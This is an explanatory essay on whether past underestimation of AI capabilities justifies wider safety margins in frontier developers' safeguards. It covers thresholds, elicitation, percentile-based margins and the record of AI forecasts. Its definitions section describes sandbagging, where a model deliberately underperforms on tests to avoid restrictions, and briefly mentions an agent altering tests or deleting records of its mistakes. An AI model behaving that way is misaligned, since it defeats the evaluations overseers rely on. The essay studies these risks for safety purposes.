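# Should the underestimation of AI capabilities raise the standard for alignment and containment?

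## What is a safety-critical underestimation of AI capability?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models choose safeguards for each one largely by measuring what it can do. An underestimation of a model's capability is safety-critical when it leads to inadequate safeguards. The estimate may come from a test of a finished model or from a forecast made years earlier. Many underestimates are not safety-critical, because a better estimate would have led to the same safeguards.

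The practice of tying safeguards to measurements is recent. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Twelve companies now have such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### The basic terms

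Capability is what an AI system can do when it, or someone using it, tries. A model that can write a working attack on a bank's server has that capability even if it refuses nearly everyone who asks for one. Propensity is what a system tends to do. A coding assistant that could delete the records of its own mistakes, but in practice leaves them alone, has the capability but not the propensity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes the two. Under it, a developer can argue that its models will not sabotage its work by offering evidence that they are unable to do so unnoticed or that they are not inclined to.

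Testers can't observe a model's capabilities directly, so they have to elicit them with prompts, tools, extra training, and computing time. A tester who gives a model a code editor and ten attempts is eliciting more than one who allows a single attempt and no tools. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and manages its steps). Even then, OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's published policy history (2026) records that some of the company's tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a substantial shortfall in elicitation to be low.

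A model can also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. For example, a model that can solve a chemistry problem might give a wrong answer because a right one would lead to tighter restrictions. Sandbagging requires both the ability and the propensity to do it, so a model's propensities can make a measurement of its capabilities too low.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. An aligned agent told to make a program pass its tests fixes the program rather than changing the tests. Containment covers measures that limit what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals, such as running the agent on a machine with no internet connection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which lowers the likelihood of harmful actions, from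 security measures, which "limit what AI systems can access or affect". Some writers use containment more narrowly. Stelling and colleagues use it to mean the information security that stops outsiders from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself out. The broader sense applies here.

Time horizon puts a number on capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a human time $t$, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

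$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the chance is exactly one half. On METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is a statement about difficulty, in human working time. It does not mean that GPT-5 can work alone for two hours, or that it succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

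METR has also warned since May 2026 that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### How a measurement becomes a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must be in place. The developer measures the model, compares the result with the threshold, and applies the matching safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most companies' policies call for comparing test results with thresholds. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal version as an if-then rule: if an indicator of risk reaches a set level, then an indicator of how well the safeguards work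 must also reach a set level.

OpenAI's rules for cyberattacks, for example, require more protection as a model becomes more capable. A model counts as "High" if, for instance, it can carry out attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A model counts as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The rules then require OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate protections.

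To place a model on this scale, OpenAI first runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance. If the model scores below the cutoffs, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as trials by outside experts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise treats a model below every threshold as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm.

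Safety engineers would call that an inability argument, which is the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. It is one way to build a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. A developer can argue instead that its safeguards would prevent harm from a capable model, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Above a capability threshold, the developer needs one of these other arguments. Below it, inability can be the whole safety case, which then depends entirely on measuring the model's capabilities correctly.

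Companies differ in how firmly they bind themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite kept a table of thresholds but asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and largely leaves open how a developer should make that argument. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is also difficult. That same month, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its newest model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

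In August 2026, a preliminary capability estimate led OpenAI to restrict its own staff's use of Astra, then an unreleased model. After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Earlier models had been rated no higher than High. The company moved to isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements.

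### When the same error matters and when it does not

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on skill at cyberattacks and sets thresholds at 60 and 85. Below 60, it sells the model to anyone and lets staff run it with ordinary internet access. At 60, it starts vetting customers, monitoring use and running the model only on isolated machines. At 85, it stops training until it has stronger safeguards. Suppose also that the developer has four models and underestimates all of them.

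| Model | Measured score | True score | Error | Distance from measured score to next threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | Right |
| B | 55 | 65 | 10 | 5 | Too weak |
| C | 65 | 75 | 10 | 20 | Right |
| D | 58 | 61 | 3 | 2 | Too weak |

The developer sells Model B openly, including to people it would have turned away. Nobody monitors how these customers use the model, even though every employee has followed the procedure, because the rules for a score of 55 don't require monitoring. Equally large errors about A and C cause no harm, but an error of only three points leaves D underprotected.

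Whether an underestimation is safety-critical depends on the size of the error relative to the margin, which is the distance between the measured capability and the capability that the safeguards are built to withstand. In this example, the lighter safeguards are adequate up to a score of 60, so B has a margin of 5 and an error of 10. A developer can deliberately widen the margin, as Google does by setting an alert slightly below each of its main thresholds. Anthropic also took distance into account in an older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, which let a model keep the lighter protections if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

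The table has a column for the true score, but real developers have only the measurement, which can be very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a rule had set a threshold at eight hours, the central estimate would have put the model well below it, but the interval shows that the true value could still have been above it.

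In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the problem as a gap, $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, between what AI systems can do at a given time and what people and institutions can evaluate, restrain and interrupt. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand. Still, it makes clear that we can't judge safety from a capability estimate alone, without considering the particular safeguards in place. The same underestimate could be harmless at a company that isolates all its models but serious at one that isolates none.

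### Four errors under one phrase

"We underestimated AI" can describe at least four different mistakes, and evidence of one is often no evidence of another.

**A forecast proves too slow.** A company expects its models to reach a score of 60 in 2029, but they reach it in 2026. No test has failed, but isolated data centres and monitoring systems take time to build, and the company planned on having three more years. For the same reason, even the error about model A may matter later if it leads the developer to put off preparing. Comparing dated predictions with what happened provides evidence about this kind of mistake.

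**A test misses what a finished model can do.** The model already has the capability when it is tested, but the testers fail to bring it out, either because their elicitation is weak or because the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms). The evidence for this has to come from the same model. Either someone retests it with better tools, more attempts or additional training and gets a higher result, or users find the ability after release. A higher score from a newer model doesn't count, because that model may be more capable.

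**A correct measurement goes out of date.** METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and publication can come much later. When it last updated its list of results, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a figure. By METR's count, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026. At that rate, a figure for the best available model understates the time horizon of the best model three months later by a factor of about 1.8. A measurement of one particular model can also become outdated if the developer trains it further or someone writes a better scaffold for it. The relevant evidence is the dates, the version numbers, and a record of what changed between the test and the decision. Avoiding this error can conflict with avoiding the previous one, because thorough elicitation takes time. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval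 between its rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

**Someone draws the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.** Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time, and a manager concludes that it is too unreliable to be dangerous. An attacker who can make 60 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Independence is a strong assumption, since GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks, where more attempts would not have helped. The same mistake can just as easily lead to overestimation. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, so anyone who applies the software figure to office work will expect far too much. Such questions have to be settled by field trials, usage records and investigations of real incidents rather than by benchmarks. To work out how much a model speeds up research,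 for example, METR would want to know how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it and checking its output.

The remedies differ as much as the evidence does. A better forecast won't correct a test in which the model had no access to its tools. If a company applies last spring's result to this autumn's model, making the test more thorough won't solve the problem.

Some people argue that forecasters and testers have underestimated AI capability often enough to justify much stricter requirements for alignment and containment. If a developer knows that past estimates have tended to be too low, should it demand stronger evidence of alignment and build tighter containment than its latest measurement would justify? If so, how much stronger and tighter, given that stricter standards have drawbacks and that estimates of AI have sometimes been too high?

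## How would past underestimation justify stricter safety standards?

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have tended to estimate AI capability too low.
2. The causes of those errors are still at work.
3. Developers choose safeguards according to their estimates.
4. Too little protection costs far more than too much.
5. Therefore, developers should build safeguards for more capability than they estimate.

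Premise 3 describes how most companies' safety policies already work. Premise 1 depends on the record of forecasts and tests, and premise 4 depends on how much harm delays and restrictions would do compared with a serious accident.

Premises 1 and 4 can each support a margin without the other. If estimates are too low by a predictable amount, a developer should correct them even when overprotection is as harmful as underprotection. If underprotection is much worse, the developer should leave room for error even when its estimates are right on average. The first margin corrects for bias, which is the average direction and size of past errors, and the second allows for spread, which is how widely the errors vary around that average.

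### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an influential case for the first two premises in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He was answering people who wanted to put off alignment work until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) was clearly close. He thought that moment would never come, because every sign of approaching AGI would remain open to dispute. A fire alarm gets people out of a building because everyone hears it and knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving, and he expected no equivalent signal for AGI.

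His historical examples are of experts who were wrong about their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why such errors recur. The timing of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, while most forecasters know only what is generally known. Researchers also judge how far off something is by how hard it would be with today's tools, which improve quickly. He estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. He also suspected that many confident forecasts didn't come from any model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers had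 agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Two of them eventually gave tentative answers. One predicted that no system would reach 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading, where a recent result had been 50% to 60%. Within months another team reported up to 70%, which was fast progress but did not refute the prediction.

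One cause of underestimation, the gap between the leading project and everyone else, mostly affects outside forecasters and regulators, because a developer measuring its own unreleased model has the best available knowledge of it. Another cause, judging the future by today's tools, is a risk for insiders too.

Yudkowsky also doubted that institutions would correct themselves. Under what he called the law of continued failure, an organisation that makes a gross and obvious mistake is unlikely to start acting competently after the next warning. OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra based on a preliminary estimate seems inconsistent with a strict version of that law.

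The stories about Wright and Fermi are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. A reader commenting on the essay explained why with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. That last forecast was 20 times too long, although there was nothing wrong with it. Anyone who collects only forecasts made shortly before a breakthrough will find them too slow, even if the forecasters had no bias. A fair test has to include all the forecasts made at a given time, even those about things that still haven't happened.

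Yudkowsky pointed out that people had also called flight decades away when it really was. He argued that a confident "fifty years" tells us very little, because people say it both when a technology is fifty years away and when it is two years away. He thought the best forecasters had probably said that flight could come tomorrow or take decades, which is a claim about how wide the uncertainty is. He said people should start work on alignment without waiting, but he did not propose a margin for safeguards.

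Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, came closer to the full argument in 2024. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected the abilities of ChatGPT to be decades away. He treated this surprise as evidence of how uncertain the field is, not as evidence that the next forecast would also be too slow. Progress could continue at the same rate, he wrote, or it could stall and AGI could take decades. Given that uncertainty, the enormous possible losses, and the years it takes to put laws and treaties in place, he wanted "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

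### How large should the margin be?

Suppose a developer has to choose a level of protection, $s$, before it knows the true capability, $X$. If it builds too much protection, it pays a cost $a$ for each unit of excess, in slower work and lost customers. If it builds too little, it pays $b$ for each unit of shortfall, in break-ins, accidents or worse. Its expected cost is

$$C(s) = a\,E[\max(s-X,0)] + b\,E[\max(X-s,0)].$$

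Now suppose the developer adds one more small unit of protection. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that the true capability is no higher than $s$. With that probability the extra unit is unnecessary and wastes $a$. With probability $1-F(s)$ the unit is needed and saves $b$. It is worth adding protection until the two balance, $a\,F(s) = b\,(1-F(s))$, which gives

$$F(s) = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The best level of protection is therefore a percentile of the developer's beliefs about capability, and the ratio of the two costs determines which percentile. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) describes the same rule for businesses deciding how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. A newsagent who loses 99 cents on each missed sale and one cent on each unsold paper should order enough to meet demand on 99 days out of 100.

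Suppose an AI developer forecasts that its next model will have a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days for a skilled person. Past forecasts were too low by one doubling on average, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the errors, measured in doublings, are normally distributed. Each doubling of shortfall in protection is 99 times as bad as a doubling of excess, so $b/a = 99$ and the developer should build for the 99th percentile.

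Correcting the bias moves the central estimate from 16 hours to 32. The 99th percentile of a normal curve lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer should build for $32 \times 2^{2.33}$, or about 160 hours, which is four weeks of full-time work for one person. If the 16-hour estimate already corrects for the bias, the developer should build for about 80 hours.

| Cost of shortfall relative to excess ($b/a$) | Percentile | Protection if the bias still needs correcting | Protection if forecasters have already corrected it |
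|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 9 | 90th | 78 hours | 39 hours |
| 99 | 99th | 160 hours | 80 hours |

Past underestimation accounts for only a factor of two in this example. Spread and stakes together account for a factor of five, and would justify building for 80 hours even if past forecasts had not been too low on average. If errors in either direction were equally harmful, a developer with unbiased forecasts would need no margin.

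A developer can also shrink the margin by making better estimates. With the bias removed and $b/a$ still at 99, halving the spread of the errors reduces the required protection from 80 hours to about 36. The spread has to be measured from errors in the same kind of estimate, though, since forecasts made two years ahead will usually miss by more than tests of a finished model.

The calculation also assumes that a developer can increase protection in small amounts, on the same scale as capability. Real safeguards tend to come in steps. For example, a machine either has an internet connection or it doesn't, so a developer can't adjust its isolation to match a capability level of 80 hours.

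### What if the safety analysis itself is wrong?

A developer using the percentile rule has to trust its own figures for bias and spread. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied what happens when such trust is misplaced. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, started from the observation that a risk report can only give the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own reasoning is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is

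$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is unsound, perhaps because the testers used a broken tool, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 1%. The total is

$$0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011,$$

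or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total, but checking the tool could change it a great deal.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that an analysis is unsound is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examined a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. The argument took about 30 steps to show that the machine would not destroy the Earth. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than the argument's upper limit on the risk, which was two in a billion per year.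 Two researchers did find a flaw in the reasoning, after the accelerator had been running for five years.

But when those researchers repaired the argument, the estimated risk was still below one in a trillion per year. Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound, so the total risk depends heavily on $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, which is usually the hardest figure to estimate. In the AI example, changing it from 1% to 10% raises the total to about 101 in a million, and lowering it to 0.01% reduces the total to 1.1 in a million. For an inability argument, the figure depends on what else would prevent harm if the tests were wrong.

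When an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Correcting for possible flaws in the analysis therefore matters most for claims of near-certain safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that applies the same reasoning to courts, cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a disaster at a particle collider. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed analysis could just as easily have overstated the risk. If a developer put the risk at 10%, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would barely change the estimate.

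Independent safety arguments reduce this doubt quickly, though they can't remove it, since each added check may also be wrong. If a developer has two independent arguments for safety, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and either would be enough, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The total risk in the example then falls from 11 in a million to just over 1 in a million. But this requires the arguments to be independent, and two tests that rely on the same scaffold or the same team's assumptions are not.

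### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' most dramatic example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test that the United States conducted at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was nearly double the top of that range.

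Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, and made the people there seriously ill. The authorities took two days to evacuate 236 islanders. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September. The navy then expanded the danger area from 57,000 square miles to 570,000.

In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), the Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick reject the decades-old explanation that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, the more common form of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. Ord and colleagues had repeated that explanation in 2008. Bates and Chadwick report that modern simulations show only a minor contribution from lithium-7, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found much the same with its own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect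 some other flaw in the original calculations, possibly in how they represented materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

This correction makes Bravo a better example of Ord and colleagues' point. If the designers had missed only one reaction, later designers could have added it and trusted the new calculation. Instead, experts mistakenly believed for decades that they had found the flaw. A safety margin can protect against an error that nobody has identified. If the planners had treated 6 megatons as an unbiased estimate with a spread of one doubling, as in the invented AI example, the 99th percentile would have been about 30 megatons, twice the actual yield.

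Bravo is poor evidence of a general tendency to underestimate, though. It is famous because the explosion was dangerously larger than predicted. Five weeks later, another bomb in the same series, Koon, produced a far smaller explosion than predicted.

Preparing for a larger explosion would not have been enough, either. The original danger area was meant to keep other countries from gathering information, not to protect health, and the planners had also misjudged the fallout. *Castle Bravo revisited*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), recounts that a hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had produced similar contamination, but it blew out over open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands. Many planners concluded that there had been very little fallout. They then set off Bravo on the surface of a coral reef, which breaks into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly while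 still highly radioactive. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba in 1961 was more than three times as powerful but produced far less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground and much less of its energy came from fission. Wellerstein considers the Bravo disaster avoidable despite the uncertainty about yield and weather.

The AI equivalent would be a developer that prepares for a model with five times the expected time horizon but doesn't consider which networks the model can reach. A safety margin on one measurement helps only if that measurement determines the harm.

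### Does the conclusion follow?

Developers may correct for past underestimation more than once. Forecasters who have read about their own mistakes may already have raised their estimates. If so, a developer that doubles those estimates again will build for 160 hours when 80 would be right. The same thing can happen within a company. If a forecaster doubles the estimate to be safe, and a tester and the engineer who designs the safeguards each double it again, the company ends up with eight times the original figure without anyone having decided that it should.

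The remedy is to have forecasters and testers report their honest central estimate and its spread, and to add the margin only once, when choosing safeguards. Any correction for bias should be based on the errors in recent forecasts, made after people had learned from earlier ones. If it is still unclear whether a correction is needed, developers can compare the expected losses from correcting unnecessarily and from failing to correct. In the invented example, with losses counted per doubling, correcting for a bias that no longer exists raises the expected loss about 25% above the minimum, while failing to correct for a real bias raises it about 110%. Those figures favor making the correction, even at the risk of counting the bias twice, though this depends on a shortfall really being 99 times as harmful as an excess of the same size.

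The normal curve makes very large errors extremely rare, but they may be more common in estimates of AI capabilities. Suppose the spread is still one doubling but the errors follow a curve with heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). The 99th percentile rises only modestly, from 160 hours to about 197, but the 99.9th percentile rises from about 270 hours to about 1,900.

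Heavy tails can also make the expected loss infinite whatever the developer does. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) rules this out by assuming that the uncertain quantity has a finite average, but with the heavier curve, the average time horizon in hours is infinite. The percentile rule still works because the difference in loss between any two levels of protection never exceeds a fixed amount, so a developer can still compare them and find the best one.

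A short record of forecasts makes the tail hard to estimate. If the estimates of bias and spread come from only ten past forecasts, the standard correction for a small sample raises the 99th percentile from 160 hours to about 250, even if the errors are normally distributed. That correction assumes the ten errors are independent. If the same breakthrough surprised all the forecasters, their errors provide less evidence than ten independent errors would.

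The percentile rule puts no upper limit on the standard. Someone who thinks a shortfall could cause human extinction may set $b$ so high that $F(s)$ is practically 1, and the developer would then have to prepare for any capability that anyone can imagine. The rule also assumes that losses rise in proportion to the error, but a small shortfall might allow a complete catastrophe. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) extends the stock-ordering problem to losses that don't rise in proportion, and the answer is then no longer a simple percentile.

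Very high stakes can justify a standard that is demanding but still finite. Suppose any shortfall in protection causes a catastrophe a million times as bad as the burden of one doubling of protection. The developer should then keep adding protection until another doubling would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than one in a million. With the normal curve from the example, that happens at about 1,080 hours, or half a year of a person's work.

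With the heavier-tailed curve, the same calculation gives about ten billion hours. Enormous stakes and heavy tails together remove any practical limit, and no developer can meet a figure like that by gradually strengthening its safeguards. The developer can instead look for evidence that cuts off the tail, such as a limit on how much a model could improve with the computing power and time available before the next test, or it can decide not to run the model. If it doesn't run the model, it loses whatever the model would have been worth, and that is the most the argument can require anyone to give up.

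Ord and colleagues faced a similar complaint, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They replied that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is less useful to an AI developer, because a highly capable model could plausibly cause a disaster. Not having the model could also plausibly lead to deaths, for instance by slowing medical research. Bengio would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than take the risk. A developer that applies the percentile rule has to count those losses in $a$, and the larger they are, the smaller the margin it can justify.

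## Have forecasters really underestimated AI progress?

The argument for stricter standards starts from the claim that people have tended to underestimate AI capabilities. Several groups have compared large sets of dated predictions with what happened. Most of them scored every forecast that had come due, so their results are better evidence than anecdotes like those about Wright and Fermi. The record varies widely between groups of forecasters, and between test scores and effects in the wider world.

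### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked leading researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. She got 352 replies. The writer Scott Alexander graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and concluded that the researchers had been "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only result outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

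The early and late milestones involved different kinds of task, though. AI was early at writing simple programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, but late at folding laundry, phone banking and several games. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed the same survey in 2023 for the blog Planned Obsolescence and also found that language and programming had moved faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Today's most capable models work mainly through language and code, so the researchers underestimated progress in the skills that matter most for current safeguards.

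Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 740 researchers. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median date the researchers had predicted. Some of the forecasts gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

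Nine milestones came early and none came late, but none could have been late by June 2023 because the researchers' median dates all fell in 2024 or later. The confidence intervals are better evidence of underestimation. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If they had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early. However, three of the nine had already happened when Grace sent out the survey, and a single product accounts for another five.

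Alexander suspects that many of the researchers chose a distance that sounded reasonable rather than working out a date. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. Someone who always answers "about six years" will look accurate if asked six years before the event, but will be five years off if asked one year before it. The forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016, Grace's survey gave a median date of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for the automation of every occupation.

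### Forecasting tournaments

Superforecasters are people with an exceptionally good record of predicting events, mostly in world politics. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted how well the best AI models would score on several tests a year later. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, they expected about 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress on MATH.

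Later in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, held a larger tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had come due, and FRI scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Participants had given low probabilities to all four main AI results.

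| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models helped with all four results, so they were not unrelated events. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would give a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. If one advance was enough to produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. That is still a bad miss, but it is far weaker evidence of bias than 3 in 100,000. For the experts, the same calculations give 0.2% and 8.6%.

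The participants greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median expert predicted that these machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

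The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all the questions measured AI progress well. Some, for example, were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. So the lack of overall bias doesn't refute the claim that forecasters underestimated AI capabilities.

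### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, scored the answers. Few groups would have been more inclined to expect rapid progress. Most participants had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

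| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
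| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. A few of the results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks partway through the year, which makes the starting and final scores harder to compare.

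The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because it started from an old figure of $4.7 billion for the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024. The actual figure was closer to $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Some participants also gave 80% intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across all seven questions, about 77% of these intervals contained the result, which suggests that the group was roughly right about its own uncertainty overall. But the share was only 58% for revenue and 70% for Cybench.

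### Are the errors worse in dangerous areas?

Participants in the AI Digest survey made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. They expected scores to rise by 27 percentage points, and scores rose by 47. The median participant also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. If forecasters underestimate the most dangerous capabilities most, a correction based on their average error will be too small for those capabilities.

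Two results can't establish such a pattern. With five benchmarks, the hacking one would have the largest error by chance a fifth of the time. Many participants also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so some of the error came from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what AI could do.

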